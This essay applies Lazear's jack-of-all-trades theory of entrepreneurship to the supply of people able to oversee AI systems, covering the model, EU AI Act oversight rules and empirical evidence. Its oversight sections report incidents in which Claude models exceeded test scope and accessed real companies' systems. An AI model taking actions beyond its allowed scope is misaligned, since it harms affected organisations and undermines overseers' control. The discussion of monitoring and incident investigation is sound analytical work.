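# Lazear's jack-of-all-trades theory and the supply of people able to oversee AI systems

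## Human overseers of AI systems and the question about their supply

The jack-of-all-trades theory is a labour economics account of who starts a business and who takes a job. In *Entrepreneurship*, the Stanford economist Edward Lazear (2003) proposed that founders are competent at many things but may not excel at any one of them. People with a single outstanding skill, whom he called specialists, do better selling that skill to an employer. The theory also predicts fewer founders in lines of business that require more independent skills, meaning skills where you can infer little about someone's ability in one from their ability in another.

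People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be scarce for a similar reason. An overseer is a person who monitors, evaluates, audits or investigates an AI system and can act on what they find. Some of what these systems do makes sense only to somebody who knows several fields, such as software security, biology and machine learning, and few people know all three. If AI also takes over the work through which people used to learn such skills, capable overseers could become fewer just when there is most for them to do. They could also become more numerous, because an AI tool can provide a skill that a person lacks.

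### What overseers do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation explicitly assigns someone to monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer who approves everything contributes nothing. Their running example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to check CT scans of the head for bleeding. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient. A system designer monitors the tool's performance across many patients and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer who reads patient reports can order the retraining.

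With the most advanced general-purpose models, the work takes four main forms: live monitoring, evaluation before release, outside audit and the investigation of incidents.

In live monitoring, people watch a system while it works, usually through software that raises alerts. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors look for plain mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant information has to reach the overseer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Better dashboards help with the first two steps, but interpretation depends much more on what the person already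 knows. For example, a log entry recording a connection to an outside server means little to somebody who has never worked with networks.

Evaluators set a model tasks under controlled conditions, ideally before its release, to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that went wrong, a "capture-the-flag" exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, by the time it published *Building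 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring of the tests, so evaluators now need live monitors too.

An AI auditor gives an independent judgement on a system or its developer, usually from outside the company. Some developers invite auditors in, as when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The law can also provide for audits. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI law, can enter a company's premises, copy its records and ask its staff for explanations. It may also appoint independent experts and auditors, partly to supply "specific expertise or knowledge". The drafters evidently did not expect the office to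 have all the expertise it needs in-house.

After something goes wrong, investigators reconstruct what the system did, work out why, and search for other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four episodes in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found the first three episodes by searching transcripts, the stored records of what a model wrote and did. After the fourth came to light, it widened the search to hundreds of millions of transcripts.

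### Why general-purpose agents raise questions that span fields

A good radiologist can tell whether a scan-reading tool does its one task well. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, is harder to judge. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute described systems that use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents on difficult, open-ended tasks. Organisations may deploy them in critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research, and developers use them to speed up AI development. Automation now extends well beyond narrow tasks and into the research on which overseers depend. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems.

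Cross-domain behaviour is behaviour that people can judge only with knowledge of more than one field. The security-test incidents are a real example. Anthropic attributed them to a failure of operational security and two problems of alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning, where a model favours the conclusion that suits its task, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. A network engineer could have found the open connection but missed the alignment problems, and an alignment researcher could have spent weeks on the model's reasoning without seeing how exposed the test environment was.

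One person does not necessarily have to know both halves. AISI assigned several teams to repair its test environment, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which looks like specialists working side by side. Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to be spread over people and organisations. When they tried out their planning template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, they found that good answers needed people with different expertise. But dividing the work means passing findings from one person to another, which loses time and information. Somebody also has to realise that a strange log entry is a matter for the alignment team, and how much breadth that person needs is one of the main uncertainties in the argument.

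### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that creates demand for overseers. It classifies certain uses of AI as "high-risk", and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among them. Two relevant provisions of the Act impose duties on different parties.

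Article 14 is about design, and the duty lies with the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

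- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and border control.

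Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not specify how much competence is necessary, or in which fields.

Neither requirement applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). Before the amendment, every rule in the Act was to apply by August 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The start was delayed partly because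 the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

The same amendment weakened a duty that might have helped to produce overseers. Article 4 had required companies to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. The amended article requires them only to take measures that help develop that literacy.

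How much the Act raises demand for able overseers, as opposed to people with the job title, will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A company could probably satisfy a checklist with a short course and a certificate, but it would need people who catch errors to pass an experiment. The Act also regulates general-purpose models through a separate chapter, and much of the work on agents described above falls outside Articles 14 and 26.

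### Automation, assistance and unaided skill

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between an AI system "executing or assisting a task", a difference that affects who learns what. Their hospital example covers both.

Automation means that AI, rather than a person, does a task. For example, a triage system that sorts head scans with hardly any human involvement automates the sorting.

Assistance means a person does the task with AI help. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, while the radiologist reads the image and decides.

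Unaided skill is what a person can do or detect without the tool. In the hospital example, it is the share of bleeds the same radiologist would find with the software switched off.

A radiologist with a good AI assistant may find more bleeds than before while losing unaided skill, and nobody will notice the loss until the tool fails. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may reduce the expertise people need to oversee it, as they practise less and get less feedback on their own judgement. Automation carries a different risk, because beginners cannot learn from doing a task that people no longer do.

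Overseers also use AI in both ways, and they have little choice. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years. The search found no further incidents of similar severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had also relied on an AI agent, and it missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts while gathering material for outside scrutiny by METR, and one contained the fourth incident.

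### The argument about supply

The worry about overseers is an argument in four steps:

1. Broad people are scarce where specialising pays better, and scarcer still where a job needs many independent skills.
2. Overseeing general-purpose AI systems needs breadth.
3. Automation changes what employers pay for breadth, and it changes the training through which people acquire it.
4. The supply of people able to oversee AI may therefore shrink.

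The claim about scarcity comes from Lazear's model, in which a founder's income depends on their weakest skill and a specialist's on their strongest. The claim that oversight needs breadth is less well supported. The incidents described above all involve one developer's models, and they show that the problems span several fields, but not that each overseer must know several fields. The claim about automation doesn't settle whether the supply of broadly skilled people would rise or fall. If AI does specialised work cheaply, employers might pay more for people who can combine fields, which would give more people a reason to learn several. If it removes the junior posts where people learn a second or third field, fewer would be able to do so. The conclusion holds only if the second effect is larger than the first.

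Applying the theory to overseers is an inference. Lazear wrote about founders, defined as people who say they were among those who first established a business, and he tested his predictions on Stanford business school graduates. Researchers have since applied the theory to founders who use AI, but nobody appears to have applied it to people who oversee it.

There is a decent reason to apply Lazear's theory to overseers. Lazear argued that founders need breadth even when they hire others to do the work, because they must know enough about each field to judge the applicants. An overseer who reads a specialist's finding or an AI system's output outside their own field is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker on pay. A founder who combines skills well can keep much of what the combination earns, while an overseer usually draws a salary, and the harm they prevent would mostly have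 fallen on other people.

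## Lazear's model of who becomes a generalist

Lazear's model treats starting a business as a choice between two ways of earning money from the same skills. Lazear first presented it in a working paper, Lazear (2002), then in a four-page article in the *American Economic Review* in 2004 and a full-length one in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2005. The core hardly changed between drafts, although by September 2003 Lazear had cut several predictions about income from the list of main results.

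### The choice between depth and breadth

Suppose that there are only two skills, x1 and x2, and that the size of each is what it would earn in a specialist job. A specialist uses only the better skill:

specialist's income = max[x1, x2]

An entrepreneur needs both, and the weaker skill sets the limit:

entrepreneur's income = λ min[x1, x2]

λ (lambda) is the market value of a generalist's work per unit of their weakest skill. If λ is 1.5, a founder whose weaker skill is worth 600 earns 900. People become generalists if their income as a generalist, λ min[x1, x2], is greater than their income as a specialist, max[x1, x2]. This happens when λ is larger than the ratio of their better skill to their worse one.

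Lazear illustrates this with two people who each score 1200 on the SAT, the American university entrance test. One scores 800 in the quantitative part and 400 in the verbal part, and the other scores 600 in both. If we treat the points as income, the 800/400 person earns 800 as a specialist and 400λ as a founder, so founding a business earns them more only if λ is above 2. The 600/600 person earns 600 as a specialist and 600λ as a founder, so λ only has to be above 1. At λ = 1.5 the 800/400 person takes a job and earns 800, while the 600/600 person, who has no outstanding skill, starts a business and earns 900.

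On a graph with x1 along the bottom and x2 up the side, people with equal skills lie on the 45-degree line. Those who choose breadth lie in a wedge around it, between the lines x2 = x1/λ and x2 = λx1. People below the wedge specialise in x1, and people above it specialise in x2. At λ = 2, the wedge contains everyone whose better skill is less than twice their worse one. The wedge narrows as λ falls, and at λ = 1 its borders meet on the 45-degree line. Nobody then prefers breadth, because the smaller of two numbers can't exceed the larger, and people with equal skills, such as the 600/600 person, earn the same either way.

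The wedge starts at the origin, so it includes people who are bad at both things. Someone with skills of 60 and 60 chooses breadth at the same λ as someone with 600 and 600. Whether people choose the role therefore depends on how balanced their skills are, while how well they do it depends on the level of those skills. This didn't trouble Lazear, whose founders include the owner of a small dry-cleaning shop as well as Bill Gates. The model is harder to apply to overseers of AI systems, because someone equally weak in security and biology would be no use.

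The model also leaves a lot out. Simões (2019), in *Human Capital and Entrepreneurship*, points out that people in the model decide only once, so nobody tries a business and then goes back to a job. Lazear ignored risk, mainly because his data contained almost no information about it. He treated creativity as a higher personal λ, so a creative founder gets more out of the same raw skills, but he set it aside because it is hard to observe.

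### Where the weakest-skill rule comes from

The two income formulas look made up for the purpose, and in the September 2003 version Lazear tried to give them a firmer basis. He assumed that a firm's output is

output = Q(min[y1, y2]) × f(Y1, Y2)

where y1 and y2 are the founder's own raw skills, Y1 and Y2 are the amounts of each skill that the founder hires, and Q and f are functions describing how these turn into output. The founder pays the staff and keeps the profit.

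The result depends mainly on two further assumptions, constant returns to scale and symmetry. Constant returns to scale here means that doubling both the founder's weakest skill and the hired labour doubles output. Symmetry means that neither skill is more useful or more plentiful than the other. A founder whose weakest skill is twice as high therefore hires twice as many people of each kind and makes twice the profit. Profit is thus the weakest skill times a constant, λ.

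This explains why a founder's income should be *proportional* to their weakest skill, but not why the weakest skill should matter at all, because the formula for output already contains the min. Lazear justifies including it with a verbal argument about hiring. The formula also makes a weak skill a permanent handicap. A founder who is bad at accounting can hire any number of accountants, but the firm still gets only as much out of them as the founder's own accounting skill allows.

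Lazear admitted that the pure min and max are extreme and said he used them for convenience. The intuition holds as long as a founder's skills are complements, meaning each is worth more when the others are high, and a specialist's skills are substitutes. If a founder's strong skill could partly make up for a weak one, the model would still favour balanced people as founders, but by less.

### How scarcity sets the price

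So far λ has been a given number. In the full model it is the product of a technology parameter and a market price. The technology parameter depends on how well a person can turn raw skill into the output of a whole business. Lazear thought this parameter would be low in fields where it is hard to get others to do the work properly, and high where monitoring is easy or where technology lets one skilled manager direct a lot of work.

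Supply and demand set the price, λ. In the simplest case, a fixed number of firms, q*, each need exactly one entrepreneur. The supply of entrepreneurs is the size of the labour force, N, times the share of people inside the wedge. If λ is too low, supply falls short of q* and some firms have no entrepreneur. λ then rises, which widens the wedge, and people near its edges switch from specialist jobs until supply equals q*. Nobody chooses breadth at λ = 1, and everybody with some of each skill does if λ is high enough, so the market must clear at some value in between. Lazear noted that supply meets demand for other demand curves too, although the solution may then be at one of the extremes.

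In *Entrepreneurs*, Åstebro and Thompson (2009) solved a version of the model in which the two skills are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so every combination is equally likely. The share of people who choose breadth is then 1 − 1/λ. If the economy needs a given share of people to be entrepreneurs, λ must therefore be 1/(1 − share). For example, λ must be 1.25 if the economy needs one person in five to be an entrepreneur, and 2 if it needs half.

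In their version, specialists earn an average of 2/3, whatever λ is. Entrepreneurs earn an average of (λ + 1)/3, which is 0.75 when λ is 1.25 and 1 when λ is 2. So generalists earn more on average than specialists, and the gap grows with λ. But Lazear found that with some other distributions of skills, such as the lopsided gamma distribution, specialists earn more on average than generalists when λ is low.

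The shape of the distribution matters even more for how many people choose breadth. Lazear simulated 10,000 people with two independent, normally distributed skills and set λ at 3. Only 14% chose breadth by becoming entrepreneurs, against the 67% that Åstebro and Thompson's formula gives for the same λ. Much of that difference arises because Lazear's skills averaged about zero, which gave roughly three quarters of the simulated people at least one negative skill. Multiplying a negative minimum by 3 only lowers it, so none of these people could gain from becoming entrepreneurs. Among those with two positive skills, more than half became entrepreneurs, so I'd be wary of treating the 14% as an estimate of how rare generalists are.

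### Which skills people choose to improve

People can also change their skills by studying or by taking different jobs. In Lazear's model, each further improvement in a skill costs more as a person gets better at it. One more unit of a specialist's best skill adds one unit of income, so the specialist keeps improving that skill until the next unit costs 1. Specialists don't work on their other skill because improving it adds no income.

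A future founder earns λ for each unit of their weakest skill. If even the first bit of improvement in that skill costs more than λ per unit, the founder learns nothing. If the cost starts below λ but rises above it before the weak skill matches the strong one, the founder improves only the weak skill and stops when the cost reaches λ. This looks like specialising, but in the founder's weakest skill. Improving both skills makes sense only if the weak one catches up, and the founder then keeps them level.

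With λ at 2.5, the same 800/400 person earns 1000 as a founder. Another 50 verbal points would add 125 to that income, while another 50 quantitative points would add nothing. In a specialist job, the extra quantitative points would add 50 and the extra verbal points would add nothing.

Lazear's account of the last stage is a little loose. He compares the cost of improving each skill with λ separately, but once two skills are level, raising the minimum by one unit means raising both, so the sum of the two costs has to be below λ. With five level skills, the same applies to the sum of all five costs. Each additional skill that a job needs therefore makes it more expensive to become a good generalist, and also means that fewer people start out balanced.

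Investment also makes supply respond more to pay. At λ = 1.8, the 800/400 person would earn 720 as a founder and so prefers the job at 800. If they raised their verbal score to 500, they would earn 900 as a founder. The studying is worthwhile if it costs less than 100 and they have no better use for the effort, such as improving their mathematics. At a higher λ, more people would find such studying worthwhile.

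According to Lazear, people develop broad skills by taking varied courses and then holding a range of jobs. A future founder might spend time in finance, in human resources and as a manager. This is the part of the theory he could test on Stanford's business graduates. The model assumes that such jobs are available.

### More skills, and skills that go together

Lazear proves that each additional independent skill reduces the supply of entrepreneurs at a given λ. Anyone who wouldn't choose breadth with two skills won't choose it with three, because a third skill can't raise their minimum or lower their maximum. Some people who would choose breadth with two skills will no longer choose it with three.

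When a business requires another skill, a person can drop out of the supply of generalists either because they are too weak in that skill or because they are so strong in it that they earn more by specializing. Suppose that λ is 1.2 and a person has two skills of 600 each, so that founding a business pays 720. If the business also needs a third skill, they are better off founding it only if their level in that skill is between 500 and 720. Below 500, founding pays less than the 600 they could earn in a job. Above 720, they earn more by selling the third skill alone.

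Lazear thought that entrepreneurs had come to need more skills over the course of history. A farmer in an agrarian society needed few business skills to run a small farm and get the produce to market, whereas the founder of a modern corporation has to know how to build a worldwide business. As production became more complex, he expected the supply of entrepreneurs to fall and the premium for being one to rise, so the earnings gap between a Silicon Valley founder and their employees should be wider than the gap between a nineteenth-century farm owner and the hired hands.

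Fewer people are suited to running a business when the skills it requires are largely independent. Lazear's example is art. People with great artistic talent are not especially likely to have great business talent, so few have enough of both to make running their own studio worthwhile. He predicted that most artists would have managers. The skills needed in insurance are more closely related, because someone who can understand a complicated policy can probably also handle accounts and run an office. Many people are therefore suited to running an insurance agency, and there should be many small agencies.

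Lazear concluded that an industry in which few people can run a firm will be concentrated in a small number of firms. Economies of scale also concentrate industries, so comparing car makers with restaurants would not show whether he was right.

In an appendix, Lazear proved the point about related skills more generally. He wrote the second skill as a mixture of the first skill and an unrelated random part, and showed that the share of entrepreneurs rises as the first skill gets more weight. On the graph, this moves more people towards the 45-degree line and into the wedge. The result depends on the two skills having similar values. If everyone's second skill were exactly a third of their first, the two would be perfectly correlated, but nobody would choose breadth until λ passed 3.

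If the model carries over to AI overseers, supply falls as the job requires more unrelated fields, but a long list of required skills is not necessarily a problem. Machine learning and software security both involve a lot of programming, so a person who is good at one has a head start in the other. Biology has less in common with either, so requiring it too would reduce supply more.

### A worked example with several skills

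Lazear didn't put numbers on the effect of extra skills, but Åstebro and Thompson's example can be extended to do so. In this illustration, which comes from neither source, each person has k independent skills, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a generalist's income is λ times the lowest of them.

Start with a person's best skill and call it m. The other k − 1 skills can be anywhere between 0 and m with equal probability. The person chooses breadth if all of them are above m/λ. Each one has a probability of 1 − 1/λ of being above that line, and they are independent, so

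share choosing breadth = (1 − 1/λ)^(k−1)

When k = 2, this is Åstebro and Thompson's formula. The last column of the table instead gives the λ needed to keep 1% of people in the role.

| Independent skills needed | Share choosing breadth at λ = 2 | Share choosing breadth at λ = 3 | λ needed for 1% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 25% | 44% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 20% | 1.46 |
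| 10 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 2.50 |

At λ = 2, each extra skill required halves the supply of generalists, so going from two skills to five cuts it by a factor of eight. The λ needed to attract a fixed share of the population rises more slowly. To attract 1%, an employer has to raise λ from 1.01 to 1.46 when the number of skills goes from two to five. With ten skills λ has to be 2.50, so a generalist must earn two and a half times what their weakest skill would bring in on its own.

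More people choose a job when some of the skills it needs are related. If a job needs five skills but three of them always come in equal amounts, those three count as one. The job then has three independent requirements, and 25% of people choose it at λ = 2 instead of 6.25%. Real skills lie somewhere between fully independent and perfectly correlated. The percentages are not estimates for any actual occupation, because abilities are not uniformly distributed and people don't pick up skills at random.

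### Why the model does not say that generalists are rare

Lazear's model explains who chooses breadth at a given price. It does not show that balanced people are rare, because the share who choose breadth can range from almost nobody to almost everybody. With two independent skills and λ = 2, it is half the population.

Posts can still be filled when supply is small. In the version with a fixed number of firms, the number of entrepreneurs is always q*. If the work comes to need another independent skill, λ rises until q* people are again willing to do it, and the scarcity shows up entirely as higher pay. Lazear applied this reasoning to an apparent counterexample, in which one skill ran up to 100 and the other only to 1, so the highest earners could be specialists. He called the example anomalous, partly because so few people would be strong in both skills that λ would tend to rise and correct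 it.

A lasting shortage therefore requires something outside the basic model. For instance, pay might fail to rise, which is a real possibility for AI auditors, or the job might require a minimum level of competence. The uniform example can illustrate the second case.

If a generalist is useful only when every one of their skills is above 0.5, and there are ten independent skills, about 0.1% of people qualify. At λ = 2, all of them already choose to be generalists, because twice their weakest skill is more than 1 and no specialist can earn more than 1. They make up half of the 0.2% of people who choose the role. If λ rises to 3, the share choosing the role rises thirteenfold to 2.6%, but none of the newcomers has all ten skills above 0.5. An employer who counted applicants would wrongly think that the shortage was over.

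In this example, higher pay can add *competent* generalists only by persuading people to improve their weakest skills. If the comparison between overseers and founders holds at all, the part of Lazear's model about investing in skills matters more for overseers than the part about choosing between jobs. Improving those skills takes time, and people need somewhere to learn them.

### Breadth without the weakest-skill rule

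Lazear later gave another explanation for generalists that doesn't assume a person's weakest skill determines their income. In *Leadership*, Lazear (2010) defined leaders as people who make the right decision more often than their peers, and supposed that they face two kinds of problems. A person's chance of solving a problem depends on their ability in the relevant field. The question is whether it is better to split the same total ability evenly or unevenly between the two fields.

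Whether balance or specialising is better depends on how the chance of success rises with ability. If returns diminish, meaning the first bit of knowledge in a field helps more than the last, balance is better when both kinds of problem are common. If returns increase, specialising is better. Lazear argued that returns must diminish for very able people, because a probability can't go above 1, and concluded that the best leaders would be generalists. A lopsided leader in this model still solves some of the problems, whereas under the weakest-skill rule a founder with no ability in one field earns nothing.

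Whether a generalist solves more problems than a specialist also depends on the mix of problems. Suppose that everyone has a total ability of 1 to divide between two fields, and that the chance of solving a problem is the square root of one's ability in its field. If problems in the two fields are equally common, a person who divides their ability equally solves 71% of them and a complete specialist solves 50%. If nine problems in ten are in one field, the balanced person still solves 71%, but a specialist in that field solves 90%.

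Lazear expected new technical fields to look like the nine-in-ten case, because their unanswered questions are mostly about the technology. He predicted that specialists would lead these fields more often than they lead established industries. AI oversight is a new technical field, so anyone applying his earlier model to it should be cautious. Under the 2010 model, machine learning specialists are the better overseers if most problems with AI systems are machine learning problems. Generalists are better only if the problems are spread over several fields, as they were in the security-test incidents.

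People may also develop broad skills for reasons that have little to do with pay. *Risk, Balanced Skills and Entrepreneurship* (Hsieh, Parker and colleagues, 2017) proposes that cautious people invest in balanced skills, which makes them more likely to start a business. This partly reverses the usual view of founders as risk-takers. It also means that people could acquire broad skills as a form of insurance rather than because λ is high.

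Åstebro and Thompson proposed a rival explanation that is harder to tell apart from Lazear's model. In their "taste for variety" account, a founder's income depends on the average of the two skills, so balance has no special value. Some people enjoy varied work and will accept less money to get it, either by moving from job to job or by running a business. They would therefore have held many different roles before becoming founders, as Lazear also predicts. But founders with varied experience should earn less under this account, whereas under Lazear's model they should earn more because they have been improving their weakest skills.

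## How well Lazear's theory fits the evidence

Economists have found in several countries that people who start businesses tend to have had varied careers. This finding fits Lazear's theory and the taste-for-variety account equally well. There is much less evidence on the questions that would separate the two, such as whether varied work makes people more capable or whether founders with broad experience earn more.

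### Lazear's Stanford data

In the late 1990s Stanford surveyed the alumni of its business school. About 40% replied, which gave Lazear the job histories of roughly 5,000 people, with up to five roles recorded for each job. In 6.6% of about 27,000 jobs, the person had helped to found the business. That share rose steeply with the number of roles the person had held before taking the job:

| Earlier roles | Share of jobs that were founding jobs |
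|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 3% |
| 3 to 16 | 10% |
| More than 16 | 29% |

Anyone with more than 16 roles has probably had a long career, so the table partly reflects experience. But the number of roles still predicted founding when Lazear held years of experience constant. In his main estimates, one more role raised the chance that the next job would be a founding job by about one percentage point. No other variable in those estimates predicted founding as well, although all the variables together explained only about 4% of the variation.

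Among people with the same number of roles, those who had stayed longer with each employer were more likely to start a business. Lazear took this as evidence against the idea that founders are impatient or love risk, since such people would also change employers often.

The course records, which covered almost 2,000 of the graduates, gave weaker results. Lazear measured how lopsided a student's studies were by subtracting the average number of courses per field from the number in their most-studied field. Founders averaged 2.36 and everyone else 2.51. This measure was statistically significant at the 5% level in one of three specifications, but not once Lazear controlled for the number of entrepreneurship classes taken. The gap between a student's best and worst grades by field, which comes closest to the balance of skills in the model, never predicted founding significantly. Neither measure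 predicted founders' later earnings. If anything, lopsided founders earned slightly more, whereas the weakest-skill rule implies that they should earn less.

The strong Stanford result is about the number of roles, which measures breadth rather than balance. A person could hold ten roles and still be far better at one than at the rest.

Lazear also repeated the analysis for senior general managers, such as chief executives and presidents, and found that an extra role had almost the same effect as it did for founders. Many of these managers were presumably salaried employees, whom the basic model treats as specialists. This gives some support for applying the theory to overseers, who are usually employees too. But it also makes the founder result less distinctive, because companies often move promising people through several posts before promoting them.

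### Tests outside Stanford

Stanford's business graduates are an unusual group, but according to Åstebro and Thompson, the economist Joachim Wagner tested the theory on a large random sample of the German labour force and again found that people with more varied roles were more likely to be self-employed. Wagner also studied Germans who were still setting up a business, and *Skill Variety, Innovation and New Business Formation* (Hessels, Brixy and colleagues, 2014) cites both studies as support for Lazear. Self-employment is a looser test of the theory, though, because it includes people such as handymen who work alone. Lazear deliberately left them out because they have less need to combine different skills.

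*Are the self-employed really jacks-of-all-trades?* (Lechmann and Schnabel, 2012) tested the theory's assumptions with German data. It found that the self-employed perform more tasks and need more skills than employees, but its results contradicted part of what Lazear had assumed. In particular, the idea that founders need not excel at anything looks doubtful. *The Skill Balancing Act* (Bublitz and Noseleit, 2011) used a German survey from 2005 and 2006 of the skills people applied at work, and found that entrepreneurs used more expert-level skills than employees did.

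Bublitz and Noseleit also compared employees with one another, whereas most tests of the theory treat them all as specialists. Entrepreneurs had the most balanced skills, followed by employees of small firms and then employees of large ones. The gap between small and large firms disappeared among the best-paid quarter of employees. Some employees are therefore generalists, and they're more common where fewer colleagues share the work.

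Balanced skills were associated with higher income only among people whose skills were also strong. The income gain was largest for entrepreneurs and smaller in larger firms. This finding fits oversight better than Lazear's wedge does, because the wedge doesn't depend on how good people's skills are.

Broad skills seem to help people who have already decided to start a business get it going. In *Balanced skills among nascent entrepreneurs* (2012), Stuetzer and colleagues studied new ventures with high potential. Hessels and colleagues report that founders in that study with broader skills completed more of the steps in setting up a firm.

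Hessels and colleagues then separated two things that Lazear had treated as one. Variety means having worked in different fields, while balance means being a generalist rather than having one main strength. Among Germans and Dutch people who were trying to start a business, those with varied experience were more likely to succeed, especially if the business was introducing something new. Being a generalist made no difference, although it should have helped if success depended strictly on a person's weakest skill.

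The test is limited because Lazear's theory is mainly about who *chooses* to start a business, and people with badly unbalanced skills may never have tried. But the test leaves open the possibility that a specialist with some experience of other fields does as well as an all-rounder. Nobody has tested this on overseers. If it held for them, a machine learning specialist who had spent a year in security might be good enough, and such people should be much easier to find than people equally strong in both. Bublitz and Noseleit also point out that the theory doesn't cover founding teams, where specialists can make up for each other's weaknesses.

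### Senior executives

In his later work on leadership, Lazear returned to the Stanford graduates to see who reached top company posts, such as chief executive or chief financial officer. Among people with at least 15 years of experience, those who had held only one or two roles had a 2% chance of moving into a top post in their next job, and those who had held at least five had an 18% chance. The effect looks more modest with other characteristics held constant. An extra 3.4 roles raised the chance by 1.4 percentage points, in a sample where about 7% of all jobs were top posts.

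Taking a varied mix of courses significantly predicted reaching a top post, though it had only weakly predicted founding a business. Graduates with better grades were less likely to reach a top post. Lazear suggested that leaders need street smarts as well as academic ability, and that Stanford probably admitted students with weaker grades because they had some other outstanding quality. If so, admissions could have produced a trade-off between grades and leadership that doesn't exist in the wider population.

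*Human Capital and Career Success* (Frederiksen and Kato, 2018) provides a more representative test. It used official registers covering all Danish workers and found that breadth mattered for appointments to top management, especially in mature firms. This is consistent with Lazear's prediction that new technical fields would rely more on specialists, although a young firm can operate in an old field. Lazear couldn't test the prediction because the Stanford data contained only 19 top posts in high-tech industries. The evidence on executives is therefore most limited for fields like AI oversight.

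Pay is another way to see whether companies value breadth. Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2012), in *Generalists versus Specialists*, studied the careers of almost 4,500 chief executives who ran American companies in the S&P 1,500 index between 1993 and 2007. They scored each executive on how many positions, companies and industries they had worked in, and on whether they had already run another company or worked for a conglomerate. Executives who scored above the median earned 19% more, or nearly a million dollars a year more, than otherwise similar executives who scored below it.

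Chief executives with general experience still earned a premium when Custódio and colleagues controlled for traits of each executive that don't change over time, so innate talent can't easily explain it. Weak boards don't seem to explain it either, because general experience raised pay just as much in well-governed companies. The premium was largest when a company hired someone for a complicated job such as a restructuring or an acquisition.

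But this score measures a different kind of generalist, one whose experience transfers between companies. A finance director who had done the same job in five industries would score highly without knowing much beyond finance. Custódio and colleagues also found no significant relation between the score and company performance. People with transferable skills can threaten to leave, which helps them bargain for higher pay whether or not they do better work. Similarly, a high salary for an overseer with broad experience wouldn't prove that they catch more errors.

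### Whether people learn breadth or start with it

Lazear saw two possible reasons why people who have held many roles become founders. They might have been good at many things to begin with, and so could fill many roles, or they might have taken on the roles to learn. Lazear was content with either because both fit his theory, but they lead to different conclusions about what happens if varied jobs disappear.

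Silva (2006), in *The Jack-of-All-Trades Entrepreneur*, tried to separate the effect of varied experience from that of fixed traits, such as talent or temperament, using the work histories of Italian heads of household. When Silva compared different people, the result was much like Lazear's. Each additional earlier role was associated with a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of being an entrepreneur, in a sample where about 20% of jobs were entrepreneurial. Silva then compared each person with themselves at different points in their career, which removes the influence of fixed traits. The estimates from this comparison were slightly below zero and not statistically significant.

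Silva also compared the number of roles people had held so far with the number they held over their whole career. If people learn from roles, the number so far should matter. If they have a fixed talent for many things, the career total should predict entrepreneurship better, because it indicates what they were capable of all along. The career total was a strong predictor and the number so far wasn't. However, the career total includes roles people took on after they became entrepreneurs, so it may partly be a result of entrepreneurship.

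Silva's evidence isn't strong enough to support the conclusion that breadth, if it matters at all, matters as an innate ability. People in the sample had held only 1.6 earlier roles on average, which leaves little change within each career to study. Silva also counted self-employed people with no staff as entrepreneurs, which Lazear did not. And the margin of error is wide enough that each extra role could have a real effect of about 1.5 points, more than half of the original estimate.

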